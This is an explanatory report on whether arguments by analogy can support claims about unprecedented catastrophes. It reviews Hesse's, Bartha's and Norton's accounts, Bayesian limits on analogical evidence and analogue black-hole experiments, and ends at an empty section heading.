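# Whether analogies can support claims about unprecedented catastrophes

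## What an argument by analogy is, and what makes a catastrophe unprecedented

An argument by analogy draws a conclusion about an unfamiliar case from a familiar one, on the ground that the two are alike. An unprecedented catastrophe is a disaster of a kind or scale that has never occurred, though parts of it may have. Human extinction is the extreme example. Analogies matter a great deal in debates about such catastrophes because there is no record of the event itself, so people have to argue from the record of something else.

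People who warn of an unprecedented catastrophe point to conquests that destroyed whole societies, or to introduced species that wiped out native ones. People who dismiss the warning point to earlier technologies that frightened the public and then did little harm. Governments have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and on some of these questions they have little to go on besides comparisons. This raises the question of when a comparison is evidence and when it only helps an audience picture the claim. One proposed answer is the asymmetry thesis, which this report tests. It holds that analogies can support the claim that a threat is real but not the claim that it is absent.

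### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reduces an argument by analogy to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that a known case, the source (S), resembles an unknown case, the target (T), in certain known respects. The second is that S has some further feature Q. The conclusion is that T plausibly has Q or something similar to Q. The word "plausibly" is necessary because the conclusion can be false even when both premises are true.

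The stock example comes from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets may have inhabitants. The planets, Reid observed, all orbit the Sun and take their light from it, as the Earth does. Several have moons, and they turn on an axis. It was therefore "not unreasonable to think" that living creatures inhabit them too. The philosopher Mary Hesse, in a book of 1966, devised a table for arguments of this type, with one column for each case. With Mars as the target, Reid's argument fills it like this:

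| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known likenesses | orbits the Sun | orbits the Sun |
| | has a moon | has moons |
| | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| | subject to gravity | subject to gravity |
| Inferred likeness | supports life | may support life |

The table is slightly neater than Reid's own argument. The row on moons cannot have been part of his case for Mars, because astronomers did not find the moons of Mars until 1877.

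Hesse distinguished the relations that run across such a table from those that run down it. A horizontal relation is a likeness or difference between the two columns, such as the match between the Earth's orbit and that of Mars. A vertical relation connects items within one column, such as the Earth's orbit, or its moon, and the fact that the Earth supports life. Reid gives four horizontal matches but says very little about the vertical relations. If life does not depend on having a moon, for example, the moons of Mars are irrelevant to his argument. Much of judging an analogy consists of asking whether the conclusion depends on the features being compared.

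The names for the contents of the columns go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) defined the positive analogy between two objects as the set of things true of both, and the negative analogy as the set of things true of only one. Mars's greater distance from the Sun and longer year are part of its negative analogy with the Earth. Keynes also distinguished the known analogy from the total analogy, which only complete knowledge would reveal. A further term, the neutral analogy, covers features of the source that the target may or may not share. Nobody knew in 1785 what the air of Mars was made of, so its composition belonged to the neutral analogy. The conclusion of the argument also starts there, and the argument is meant to give a reason for moving it into the positive analogy. When the target is an event that has not happened, the neutral analogy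 tends to be very long, and people who argue by analogy seldom write it out.

Keynes also used "negative analogy" for differences among the sources, which can mislead a modern reader because the term now usually covers only differences between a source and the target. David Hume had remarked that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet only a long run of trials makes anyone confident of how the next one will taste. Keynes replied that Hume should have varied the trials, using eggs from the town and from the country, in January and in June. If eggs that differ in all these ways still taste alike, the differences evidently do not matter. Differences among sources can therefore strengthen an argument, while a difference between a source and the target may ruin it.

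### What an analogy can do

Some analogies only explain or illustrate. A physics teacher may compare the current in a wire to water in a pipe, and the comparison helps the pupil, but the evidence for the law of current comes from measurements on wires. A fair test of whether an analogy supports a claim or only illustrates it is whether the claim would be less well supported without it. The result depends on how people use the comparison as well as on what they compare. Engineers, for example, have used a related similarity, between the equations for ideal fluid flow and those for twisted solids, to predict the stresses in a planned structure from water running through a model made of pipes.

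Even an analogy used only as a picture can affect what researchers look for. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as resonating like tuning forks, and for years they searched the lines in light spectra for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator. Quantum theory later explained the lines entirely differently.

An analogy can give a claim prima facie plausibility, meaning enough initial support to deserve investigation, without giving it a degree of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to passing an initial screening. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as remedies for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that the compound might also share morphine's narcotic effects. The guess was plausible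 enough to justify trials without an estimate of its probability, and the trials, on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people, showed that meperidine relieves pain.

An analogy gives a claim probabilistic support if it makes the claim more probable than it was. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance between two cases adds some probability to the conclusion, unless the resemblance is known to be irrelevant. Reid, too, claimed "some probability" for inhabited planets. Philosophers have found it hard to translate between probabilistic support and prima facie plausibility, and the encyclopedia's advice to keep them apart seems right, particularly for catastrophes. A warning can deserve an inquiry without showing that the danger has a probability of 10%, or any other figure, and the lack of a figure does not show that the inquiry would be a waste of time.

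Charles Darwin was unusually candid about how little he needed from the analogy between natural selection and the breeding of domestic animals and plants. The geologist Adam Sedgwick had complained that Darwin was departing from the spirit of inductive philosophy. In a letter to J. S. Henslow on 8 May 1860, Darwin asked why physicists might invent hypothetical waves in a hypothetical ether to explain light, while a naturalist might not invent natural selection. He wrote that the analogy, together with what naturalists knew of the struggle for existence and of variation, made the hypothesis "in some very slight degree in itself probable". The next step was to see whether it explained a large number of facts about geographical distribution, the succession of fossils, classification and embryology. Although Darwin wrote "probable", he wanted the analogy to justify trying the hypothesis, which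 is closer to prima facie plausibility. (Some scholars reject this account of how Darwin reasoned.) Darwin added that he could understand a critic who said that natural selection failed to explain the facts, which was a different complaint from saying that he had broken the rules of inquiry by proposing it.

Schaumann and Darwin could both check their guesses against something, but archaeologists sometimes can't. Pots made by the ancient Moche people of Peru have odd marks on their necks. Potters in Peru today put similar marks on their pots so that each can reclaim the right ones from a shared kiln, and researchers inferred from this that the Moche marks probably showed ownership. Analogy may be the only way to find out what the marks meant, since nobody can ask the Moche, though scholars dispute this. An argument about a catastrophe that has never happened is more like the argument about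 the pots than the one about the painkiller.

### Degrees of "unprecedented"

Calling an event unprecedented tells us less than it seems to, because novelty alone is not a sign of danger. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) observe in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* that an event that caused extinction would probably have some feature, or combination of features, new to human history. But events with new features happen all the time, and a large majority of them pose essentially no risk of extinction.

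Whether a catastrophe is unprecedented also depends on how it is described. Hardly any event is new when described broadly, but adding enough detail makes any event new. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus has many precedents as a pandemic but none as an engineered one. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) recounts that an asteroid about ten kilometres across struck the Earth 66 million years ago, so such an impact has a precedent in the planet's history but not in humanity's. The choice of description therefore determines which similarities count, and it can make a catastrophe look familiar or unprecedented before anyone offers an analogy.

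Catastrophes can be unprecedented in different ways, and sometimes only the scale is new. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 numerical claims about the probability of human extinction and comparable disasters. It describes how researchers handle a difference of scale. They assume that the sizes of events follow a particular mathematical distribution, fit it to the small events on record, and calculate the chance of a larger one. For deaths from biological attacks and for solar flares, researchers have assumed a power law, under which each doubling of the size divides the chance of an event at least that large by the same factor. For deaths in influenza pandemics, another researcher assumed an exponential distribution, under which each fixed addition to the size divides that chance by the same factor. Very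 large events are far rarer under the exponential assumption. The source and the target here are events of the same kind, so the positive analogy is extensive. The weak point is the assumption that the pattern among small events continues at sizes nobody has observed.

In other cases each step is familiar and only the combination is new. Researchers can then estimate the steps separately and multiply:

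P(A, then B, then C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Several researchers have estimated the risk that research on modified influenza viruses starts a pandemic by combining the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus with the chance that biosecurity then fails. The arithmetic is transparent, but Beard and colleagues report that two sets of authors applied the same simple model to the same risk and reached probabilities that differed by a factor of more than ten million. Events can also combine in ways other than a single chain. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the example of a world so damaged by nuclear war that it cannot muster the resources to divert an asteroid.

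The hardest cases involve a new kind of cause. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "unseen risk" for a harm that a relatively small group of people sets off without knowing that it is possible, and they think it most plausible with unprecedented technologies. Their examples include advanced artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments. There may be no smaller version of the event to scale up and no set of steps with known frequencies. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins write that for entirely unprecedented developments, researchers must often rely mainly on the subjective judgement of experts. The survey by Beard and colleagues supports this. In it, 45% of the sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to data or a model, including every source on artificial intelligence. An analogy in such a case has to compare different kinds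 of cause, which are already known to differ in many ways.

### Why such claims resist testing

The astronomer Carl Sagan joked on television in 1983 that a theory about the end of the world can be verified by experiment at most once. Rowe and Beard (2018) start from this joke in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no frequency of human extinction to measure. There are records of other species' extinctions, supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear near misses, but they bear on human extinction only by analogy, and how they do so is partly a matter of judgement.

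In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) had no historical record from which to estimate the risk of extinction from biological weapons. They used surveys of experts, earlier risk assessments and simple models instead, and asked readers to treat the results as initial guesses. One of the surveys, an informal poll at a 2008 conference in Oxford, gave a median chance of extinction by 2100 of 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. The participants had a long history of natural pandemics to consider but no engineered pandemic, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought the estimates were likely to be highly subjective.

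Unprecedented catastrophes are hard to forecast for reasons besides the lack of a record. Existential risks tend to arise where social, environmental and economic systems interact, and such systems are hard to model. A warning can also prevent the catastrophe it predicts if people act on it, so the catastrophe's absence would not show that the warning was mistaken. It is also hard to know which experts to trust. In other fields, researchers can give more weight to forecasters who have done well on questions with known answers, but no forecaster has a track record on catastrophes that have never occurred. Researchers could score forecasters on more common, nearer-term events instead, but this would itself rely on an analogy, because it assumes that skill at forecasting those events carries over to unprecedented catastrophes.

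Sagan also held that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims with less at stake. That demand is hard to meet if one also accepts the remark about verification. Researchers can study parts of a catastrophe, for example by counting laboratory infections or dating eruptions, but they cannot study the whole. Beard and colleagues point out that in most sciences the initial probability makes little difference, because new evidence keeps correcting it. Where evidence is sparse, the initial probability has a disproportionate influence on the result, and it often comes from an analogy. Schaumann's comparison with morphine stopped mattering once meperidine had been tested in trials, but no trial will replace a comparison between human extinction and some past event, so that comparison may keep its influence indefinitely.

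## When a likeness between two cases supports a conclusion

Mill thought that every relevant likeness adds some probability to a conclusion. If so, the obvious way to judge an analogy is to list the likenesses and differences and compare the two lists. He reasoned that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the probability that they agree in some further property is 0.9.

### Why counting likenesses fails

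Mill's arithmetic needs a way of counting properties, and there isn't one. In the table comparing the Earth with Mars, "orbits the Sun" was one row, but it could have been three, since both planets follow nearly circular paths, travel in the same direction and keep close to the same plane. Mars would then score higher, although nobody would have learned anything about life there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a problem of bias. The arithmetic makes sense only if the known properties are something like a random sample, like balls drawn from an urn. In practice, people pick out likenesses or differences depending on whether they favour or oppose the conclusion.

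Even if people agreed on how to count likenesses, the count would not show whether an analogy supports a conclusion. In 1964 the philosopher Peter Achinstein compared the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among line segments. The two relations have the same logical form. Everything bears the relation to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if A bears it to B and B bears it to C, then A bears it to C. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that line segments of the same length do too, because the relation's logical form has nothing to do with why swans flock.

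*A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (Davies and Russell, 1987) gives an example in which the same likeness supports one conclusion but not another. Suppose someone examines a red robin whose legs are longer than its beak and whose beak is scratched. It is reasonable to expect the next red robin to have legs longer than its beak, but not a scratched beak. Both arguments rely on the birds being red robins, so the amount of likeness cannot explain why only the first is good. The first is good because a bird's species largely fixes its proportions but has no influence on its scratches. Most serious accounts of analogy therefore focus on how the features of the source depend on one another, though they differ on what kind of dependence is necessary.

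### Hesse's conditions

Hesse, who devised the two-column table, thought the dependence had to be causal. Under her causal condition, the known likenesses must be causally connected in the source to the feature that the argument carries over, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection holds in the target. Under her no-essential-difference condition, the properties and causal relations essential to the source must not be among the known differences. (She also required observable likenesses, such as that between an echo and a reflection. That would exclude the many good arguments in mathematics and physics that begin from a shared equation.)

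The swan example fails these conditions. They also fit the history of the theory of heat. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid would, and this comparison helped physicists develop the theory of heat conduction. But conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, and by the mid-nineteenth century James Joule and others had shown that heat is not conserved, because it can turn into work. In Hesse's view, this discovery made the analogy unacceptable, however many likenesses remained.

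Hesse's causal condition is too strict, though. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve respects in which lightning agreed with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path, crack and power to melt metals. Pointed objects attracted the electrical fluid, so Franklin suggested that they might attract lightning too, and added, "Let the experiment be made." He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction to points. He had found only that they occurred together, so Hesse's condition would have ruled out a good argument for what became the lightning rod.

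Another fault of the no-essential-difference condition is that Hesse applied it to an analogy as a whole, when a difference can undermine one conclusion without affecting another. The philosopher John Norton gives an example in *The Material Theory of Induction*. In the 1930s physicists began to treat the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. They supposed that something like the surface tension that holds a drop together also holds the particles in a nucleus together against the electric repulsion between the protons. In this model, a nucleus becomes unstable once Z²/A reaches about 42.2, where Z is the number of protons and A is the total number of protons and neutrons. Uranium-238 has 92 protons, so its value is 92²/238, or about 35.6, which is close enough to the limit to explain why uranium splits easily.

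An analogy can be reliable for one prediction and unreliable for another, so a single verdict on it can be wrong. The liquid-drop model treats an atomic nucleus like a drop of liquid, although molecules in a drop obey classical mechanics and the particles in a nucleus do not. That difference seems as essential as any, and the physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf suspected that the analogy was "only very superficial". They tested its consequences one at a time and found that the model predicted the energy levels of nuclei poorly and the limit for fission well.

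### Structure mapping

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a different test in 1983. Under her theory, called structure mapping, a good analogy matches relations and not isolated features, and it is better still if it matches a whole system of relations tied together by causes or mathematical laws. She calls this property systematicity. The theory deals well with the comparison between electric current and water in a pipe, which have hardly any visible features in common. The relevant laws are:

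voltage difference = current × electrical resistance

pressure difference = rate of flow × resistance of the pipe

In the analogy between an electric circuit and water in a pipe, voltage corresponds to pressure and current to flow, and voltage affects current in the same way that pressure affects flow. Someone who knows that doubling the pressure doubles the flow can infer that doubling the voltage doubles the current.

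The theory gives the wrong result for an argument about life on Mars. Biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and in 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay used them to argue that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is bitterly cold today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. The frozen lakes match Mars today more fully than they match the warmer ancient planet, so by the standard of systematicity they support life on Mars now more strongly than life on Mars then. But cold makes life harder, so if microbes can survive in the frozen lakes, life should be more likely on the warmer ancient Mars than on Mars today.

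Defenders of structure mapping reply that judging an inference is a separate step from drawing it. According to Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), people line up the two cases and draw candidate inferences before checking whether these contradict what they know about the target. The psychologists Lee and Holyoak found that people's confidence in a causal inference did not follow their ratings of similarity, and concluded that a theory of analogy must include causal reasoning. Colhoun and Gentner (2009), in *Outsourcing the Inference Evaluation in Causal Analogies*, repeated the experiment and defended the separate step. Whoever is right about the psychology, matching the two cases cannot supply the knowledge that cold hinders life. Structure mapping therefore explains how people build analogies better than it tests whether an analogy supports its conclusion.

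Surface resemblance can influence which comparisons people think of. In a study that Gentner describes, participants had to construct a persuasive analogy for a scenario that shared its underlying plot with a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of them used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not. Similarly, a past disaster may come to mind because it looks like the one people fear, while a case with a more similar mechanism goes unnoticed.

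### Bartha's two conditions

The philosopher Paul Bartha kept Hesse's interest in dependence but loosened her conditions. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, restates his model, first published in a book ten years earlier, which has two conditions. First, the source must have a clear link between the known likenesses and the feature that the argument carries over. The link may be causal, but it may also be a proof, an explanation or a statistical association, so Franklin's argument is acceptable. Second, there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same link could hold in the target.

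To apply the second condition, one lists the critical factors, the features of the source that the link depended on. At least one must be known to hold in the target, and none can be known to be missing. A critical difference is a difference in a feature that the source's result depended on, and one is enough to make the inference fail. Other differences may weaken the argument but cannot defeat it.

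Bartha's favourite example is geometrical. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Boxes and rectangles differ in many ways, so to judge the analogy, one starts with the proof for rectangles. If the sides are x and y, a fixed perimeter means that x + y equals a constant c. The area is then x(c − x), which calculus shows is greatest when x = c/2, so the sides are equal. The proof uses formulas for perimeter and area and a theorem about finding the maximum of a function. Boxes have corresponding formulas, and there is a corresponding theorem for functions of two variables. Because everything the proof relies on has a counterpart for boxes, the conjecture about cubes deserves to be taken seriously, and it is true.

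In real cases, researchers often find out which factors are critical as they go along. For example, Easwaran, in a review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, traces how Reid's argument for life on other planets changed in the case of Mars as knowledge grew. Life on Earth needs an atmosphere and liquid water, so the discovery that Mars lacked them greatly weakened the analogy. Then evidence emerged that Mars had once had both. Life in Antarctic ice and rock suggested that the cold was not a critical difference. The moons of Mars, which had looked irrelevant, may also matter. They are too small to have raised tides, and some scientists conjecture that life on Earth began in tide pools.

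An argument can pass Bartha's model too easily. One shared critical factor is enough if nobody knows of a critical difference, and the less people know about the target, the fewer differences they will know of. The nineteenth-century argument for the ether seems to pass. Sound waves and water waves travel through a medium, light was known to be a wave, and nobody had found a critical difference, so physicists wrongly inferred that light had a medium too.

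Bartha defends his test on the grounds that passing it makes a conclusion only prima facie plausible. Easwaran worried about how weak the test's conditions were, but was largely persuaded by an argument about buying a used car. Suppose a buyer is seriously considering a red 2006 Toyota Prius, and knows only that another car on the lot is a red Toyota. It would be odd to rule out the second car, since it could be exactly like the first, but also odd to buy it without looking at it. Similarly, a warning of a new catastrophe that passes Bartha's test is worth investigating before anyone dismisses or accepts it.

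### Norton's shared fact

Norton thinks it is a mistake to expect such tests to add up to a general logic of analogy. He argues that each new condition meets new counterexamples, and that at some point people have to use their own judgement to settle what the rules were meant to settle. In his view, a particular analogical inference is good because of a particular fact that covers both cases, which he calls the "fact of analogy".

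His clearest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon in 1610. Through a telescope, Galileo saw points of light on the dark side of the line that divides day from night on the Moon. As the line advanced, the points grew and joined the bright part. Sunrise on the Earth produces the same effect, since the light reaches the peaks before the plains. The shared fact is that in both places straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows. Given that fact, the height of a mountain is a matter of geometry. The ray that lights the peak just grazes the surface at the dividing line, so if R is the Moon's radius and d the distance along the ray from that line to the peak, the height is

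h = √(R² + d²) − R

Galileo got about four miles for the highest mountains, which compares well with modern figures.

Norton points out that the Earth contributes little to Galileo's argument that the Moon has mountains. Galileo could have used a person turning their head in a lantern-lit room, where the light catches the tip of the nose before the rest of the face. The likeness to the Earth was a convenient way to express a fact about light. Galileo took a risk in accepting that fact, because something other than shadows might have produced the patterns on the Moon. Norton argues that the way to reduce such a risk is to investigate the fact, and that a better rule for weighing likenesses against differences would not help.

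Bartha agrees that this works for Galileo, and that nearly every successful analogy eventually leads to a fact of this kind. But he objects that people often need to judge an analogy long before then. The physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks had no independent evidence that the two worked alike, because that was what they were trying to find out. Archaeologists have a similar problem when they interpret ancient European cave art by comparing it with the religious imagery of the San people of southern Africa. A rule such as "humans use certain motifs to symbolise religious concepts" is too broad to support the inference, and it is hard to state a narrower one that would.

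Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, concedes that Bartha's guidelines could be useful in practice and that scientists often identify the shared fact only at the end. But his own subject is what makes an inference good, and he does not change his view of that. A scientist can rely on a shared fact without being able to state it, just as people reason validly without having studied logic. If there is no such fact, the inference is a fallacy. Atoms do not work like tuning forks, so the physicists' inference had no warrant, which Norton calls "just as it should be".

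Bartha and Norton are partly answering different questions, and both questions arise in reasoning about catastrophes. A government that has just heard a warning cannot use Norton's standard to decide whether to investigate, because it does not yet know the shared fact that the standard requires. Bartha's test is better at that stage, but Norton's standard is the right one when someone uses the analogy as more than a reason to investigate. Saying that a past disaster makes a future one probable means claiming that something true of both would produce the same result, and that claim needs its own evidence.

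### If the mechanism is known, is the analogy still needed?

Norton's treatment of Galileo raises the problem that an analogy seems to be either redundant or worthless. If we know a general rule that anything with feature P also has feature Q, we can apply it directly to the target without using the source. Aristotle's example was that Athens should not fight Thebes because the Thebans' war against the Phocians had been an evil. Once everybody accepts that war between neighbours is always an evil, nobody needs to mention the Phocians. But if we know of no connection between P and Q, we have no reason to expect the result in the source to recur in the target.

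One answer is to try to make the analogy redundant. The nineteenth-century logician Stanley Jevons advised people never to rest satisfied with "mere analogy" but to look for the general laws governing the case. Norton's account suggests the same approach. Anyone who can explain why a catastrophe would happen should present and defend that explanation, and use the historical comparison, if at all, to help the audience follow it.

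The other answer is that there is a middle ground between knowing the rule and knowing nothing. Davies and Russell gave it an exact form. Take two cars that are both 1982 Mustangs of the same design, with the same engine and in the same condition. One is worth $3,500, so the other probably is too. To draw this conclusion we don't need to know in advance what such a car is worth. We need to know only that make, model, design, engine, condition and year settle the value, whatever it may be. Davies and Russell call this kind of knowledge a determination rule:

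Q = F(P₁, P₂, …, Pₘ)

The feature of interest, Q, is determined by the factors P₁ to Pₘ through a function F, which may be unknown. If the source and the target agree on every factor, it follows with certainty that they agree on Q, but we still need the source to learn Q's value. The first car's being red would be no reason to expect the second to be red, because the listed factors do not determine a car's colour.

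A determination rule would be ideal for judging a new hazard, but we seldom have one. It requires a complete list of the factors that matter, and nobody has such a list even in drug research, where scientists have long experience. They test drugs on animals partly to catch reactions that no theory predicted. The target must also match the source on every factor, but people call a hazard new because it differs from earlier ones in some way that might matter. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) offers a statistical version of the rule for cases where the factors only partly determine the outcome, but it also requires knowing beforehand which factors are relevant.

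Analogies can also be useful before anyone knows the mechanism, because they can suggest how to look for it. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, call these generative analogies. Their example is the physicist George Gamow, who after the discovery of the structure of DNA treated its relation to proteins as a code-breaking problem, in which a message had to be translated from an alphabet of four letters (the DNA bases) into one of twenty (the amino acids). The comparison gave biologists methods to try, though it did not predict any property of DNA. Ratti and Zuchowski argue that medicine could do the same for machine learning. Doctors rely on many drugs whose workings they don't fully understand, so how medicine tests these drugs may suggest ways to test opaque AI systems.

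Gamow's success may make generative analogies seem to succeed more often than they do. Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms were vortices failed, and people remember it largely because Kelvin was famous. Ratti and Zuchowski note that scientists usually abandon such failures without writing them up, so we cannot learn from the published record how often generative analogies succeed.

People who argue about unprecedented catastrophes usually know only some of the conditions that the outcome depends on. A real case can add to a partial explanation because a disaster that happened must have had all the necessary conditions, including any that nobody has identified. But an unidentified condition may be missing from the unprecedented case. As researchers learn more about the mechanism, they can rely on it more and on the comparison less.

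### A four-step check

The useful parts of these accounts can be combined into a short procedure. It starts after someone has stated exactly what the analogy is supposed to show, because whether a difference between the cases matters depends on the conclusion.

1. Name the mechanism that produced the result in the source.
2. List what that mechanism depended on.
3. Check whether each item on the list holds in the target.
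4. Mark every item for which nobody knows.

Suppose someone argues that an engineered influenza virus could kill tens of millions of people, because the influenza pandemic of 1918 did. In 1918 a virus to which few people were immune spread through the air, and many of those it infected then died of bacterial pneumonia. Part of the check might look like this:

| What the deaths in 1918 depended on | An engineered virus today | Result |
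|---|---|---|
| People lived and travelled close together | They still do, and travel more | Likeness |
| The virus spread easily | Depends on the virus | Unknown |
| Few people were immune | Depends on the virus | Unknown |
| Doctors had no antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia | Many countries have them | Critical difference for these deaths |

The last row removes one reason to expect a death toll like that of 1918, because antibiotics would now save many people who would have died of bacterial pneumonia then. It doesn't rule out a virus that kills people directly. The two unknown rows don't count for or against the conclusion, but researchers can use them to decide what to investigate. If most of the important rows are unknown, the comparison makes the warning prima facie plausible at best.

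The same steps apply to a reassuring comparison, such as one with an earlier technology that did little harm. The mechanism to name in step 1 is whatever kept the harm small. For either kind of comparison, it is wise to have someone who doubts the conclusion write the list in step 2, because the person making the argument has an incentive to leave out items that weaken it.

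## How much an analogy can raise a probability

An analogy that passes the four-step check makes a warning, or a reassurance, worth investigating. People often go further and say that a past disaster makes a future one more probable, but anyone who says so should have some idea how much more probable.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, so that a probability of 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99. If H is the claim that a threat is real and E is the evidence, the rule is:

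P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

The left-hand side is the odds after the evidence. The first bracket on the right is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a threat has a prior probability of 1%, and someone finds evidence that is three times as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 2.9%. The same evidence would raise a prior of 50% to 75%. Evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the probability unchanged, however striking it is.

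This formula has no term for likeness. To use an analogy as evidence, one has to say what E is, which is hard.

### The known-evidence difficulty

Someone who cites the influenza pandemic of 1918 to warn of an engineered virus is usually not telling the audience anything new. Most listeners already knew about 1918, so the pandemic had already influenced whatever probability they gave to the threat. If K stands for everything a person knows and E is part of K, then:

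P(H given E and K) = P(H given K)

If the facts behind an analogy are already known, updating on them leaves the probability unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a version of the problem of old evidence and describes two related difficulties. It isn't clear that a single statement can express everything an analogy conveys, and people may not have given a new hypothesis any prior probability to revise.

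The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who followed a rule for raising probabilities without new evidence would have to accept as fair a set of bets that was certain to lose money. His objection applies to a rule under which a good analogy raises a probability without new evidence.

Some philosophers reply that an analogy matters earlier, when people choose a prior. Wesley Salmon suggested that analogies are one of the main ways to show that a hypothesis is serious, meaning that its prior is high enough for later observations to make it the leading hypothesis. If an analogy leads someone to start at one in a thousand instead of one in a million, it makes as much difference as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000.

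This reply has two drawbacks. It gives no rule for how high the prior should be, and it means that an analogy used to set the prior can't be used again as evidence. Someone who settled on a prior of 1% partly because of the 1918 pandemic would count the pandemic twice if they then tripled the odds because of it.

A more permissive reply is that people may revise their priors without new evidence as long as they don't follow a fixed rule, which avoids van Fraassen's objection. Archaeologists do something like this when they reinterpret old finds. The encyclopedia describes this as rationality operating "without any clear rules". This probably describes fairly well what happens when an apt comparison makes someone notice a consequence of facts they already knew. But it gives no way to distinguish that person from someone who was merely swayed by a good speaker.

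The difficulty does not arise when the evidence is new. Schaumann compared meperidine with morphine just after seeing a mouse's tail curl, so he had learned something about the target, meperidine. Nobody can observe the target when it is an unprecedented catastrophe, so any new evidence has to come from the source of the analogy. Philosophers of physics have debated whether such evidence can support claims about the target.

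### Black holes and draining water

In 1975 Stephen Hawking published a calculation predicting that black holes give off heat radiation. Astronomers cannot check this by observation because the radiation would be too faint to detect against the microwaves that fill space. The calculation also relies on a theory that physicists expect to fail at very short wavelengths, which the radiation reaches when it is traced back towards the edge of the black hole.

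In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed studying the problem in a fluid. Where water drains faster than sound travels through it, sound cannot escape upstream, much as light cannot escape from a black hole. Unruh called such a system a "dumb hole", in the sense of mute. Under the right conditions, the equations for sound in the fluid have the same form as those Hawking used, and they predict that a dumb hole will emit sound as a black hole emits radiation. The fluid equations fail at the scale of atoms, and Hawking's may also fail at very small scales. But physicists can build a dumb hole and test the prediction. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the effect in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave like a single quantum object. If the sound appears even though the fluid equations fail at small scales, the prediction of radiation from black holes may also hold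 despite a similar failure.

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argued that experiments like this could confirm Hawking's prediction. The results are new evidence, so the known-evidence difficulty does not apply. Matching equations are not enough, however. Newton's law of gravity and Coulomb's law of electric force have the same form:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

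F = K × q₁q₂ / r²

Electric force and gravity both weaken with the square of the distance, but an experiment on electric charges would be evidence about gravity only if we had some reason to think they do so for a common cause, such as space having three dimensions. The analogy between black holes and dumb holes, which trap sound as black holes trap light, depends on the assumption that physics at very short wavelengths makes no significant difference to the Hawking radiation from either. Physicists have theoretical arguments for this assumption, but those arguments depend on conditions that nobody has shown to hold for black holes.

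*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) puts this reasoning into Bayesian form. Let X be the shared assumption and M the claim about the target. A successful experiment on the source makes X more probable, and X makes M more probable, so the experiment supports M. Without X, the experiment does not change the probability of M, even if the two sets of equations match perfectly.

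They also worked out how much support many different experiments could give. The increase in the probability of M can never exceed:

[1 − P(X)] × [P(M given X) − P(M given not-X)]

Adding this maximum increase to the starting probability of M gives P(M given X). Experiments on sources can at best make us certain of the shared assumption, X, and the claim about the target, M, is then only as probable as X makes it. In the plotted cases, three or four successful experiments were enough to get close to this limit if X was more likely than not to begin with.

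A list of past disasters can raise a probability only as far as the assumption linking them to the future allows. Suppose a warning cites five historical cases, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the cases were independent evidence, they would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raise a prior probability of 1% to 71%. But if all five bear on the future through one assumption, such as that stronger groups tend to displace weaker ones, they can only establish that assumption. If the threat would have a probability of 5% even if the assumption were true, no number of such cases can raise it above 5%.

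Dardashti and colleagues also showed that when X starts out more likely than not, an experiment supports the claim about the target less if physicists were already confident in their model of the source. Physicists should therefore learn more about black holes from an experiment on superfluid helium-3, which they understand less well, than from one on a Bose–Einstein condensate. A well-understood historical episode has a similar disadvantage, because people learn little from hearing about it again.

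### The charge of circularity

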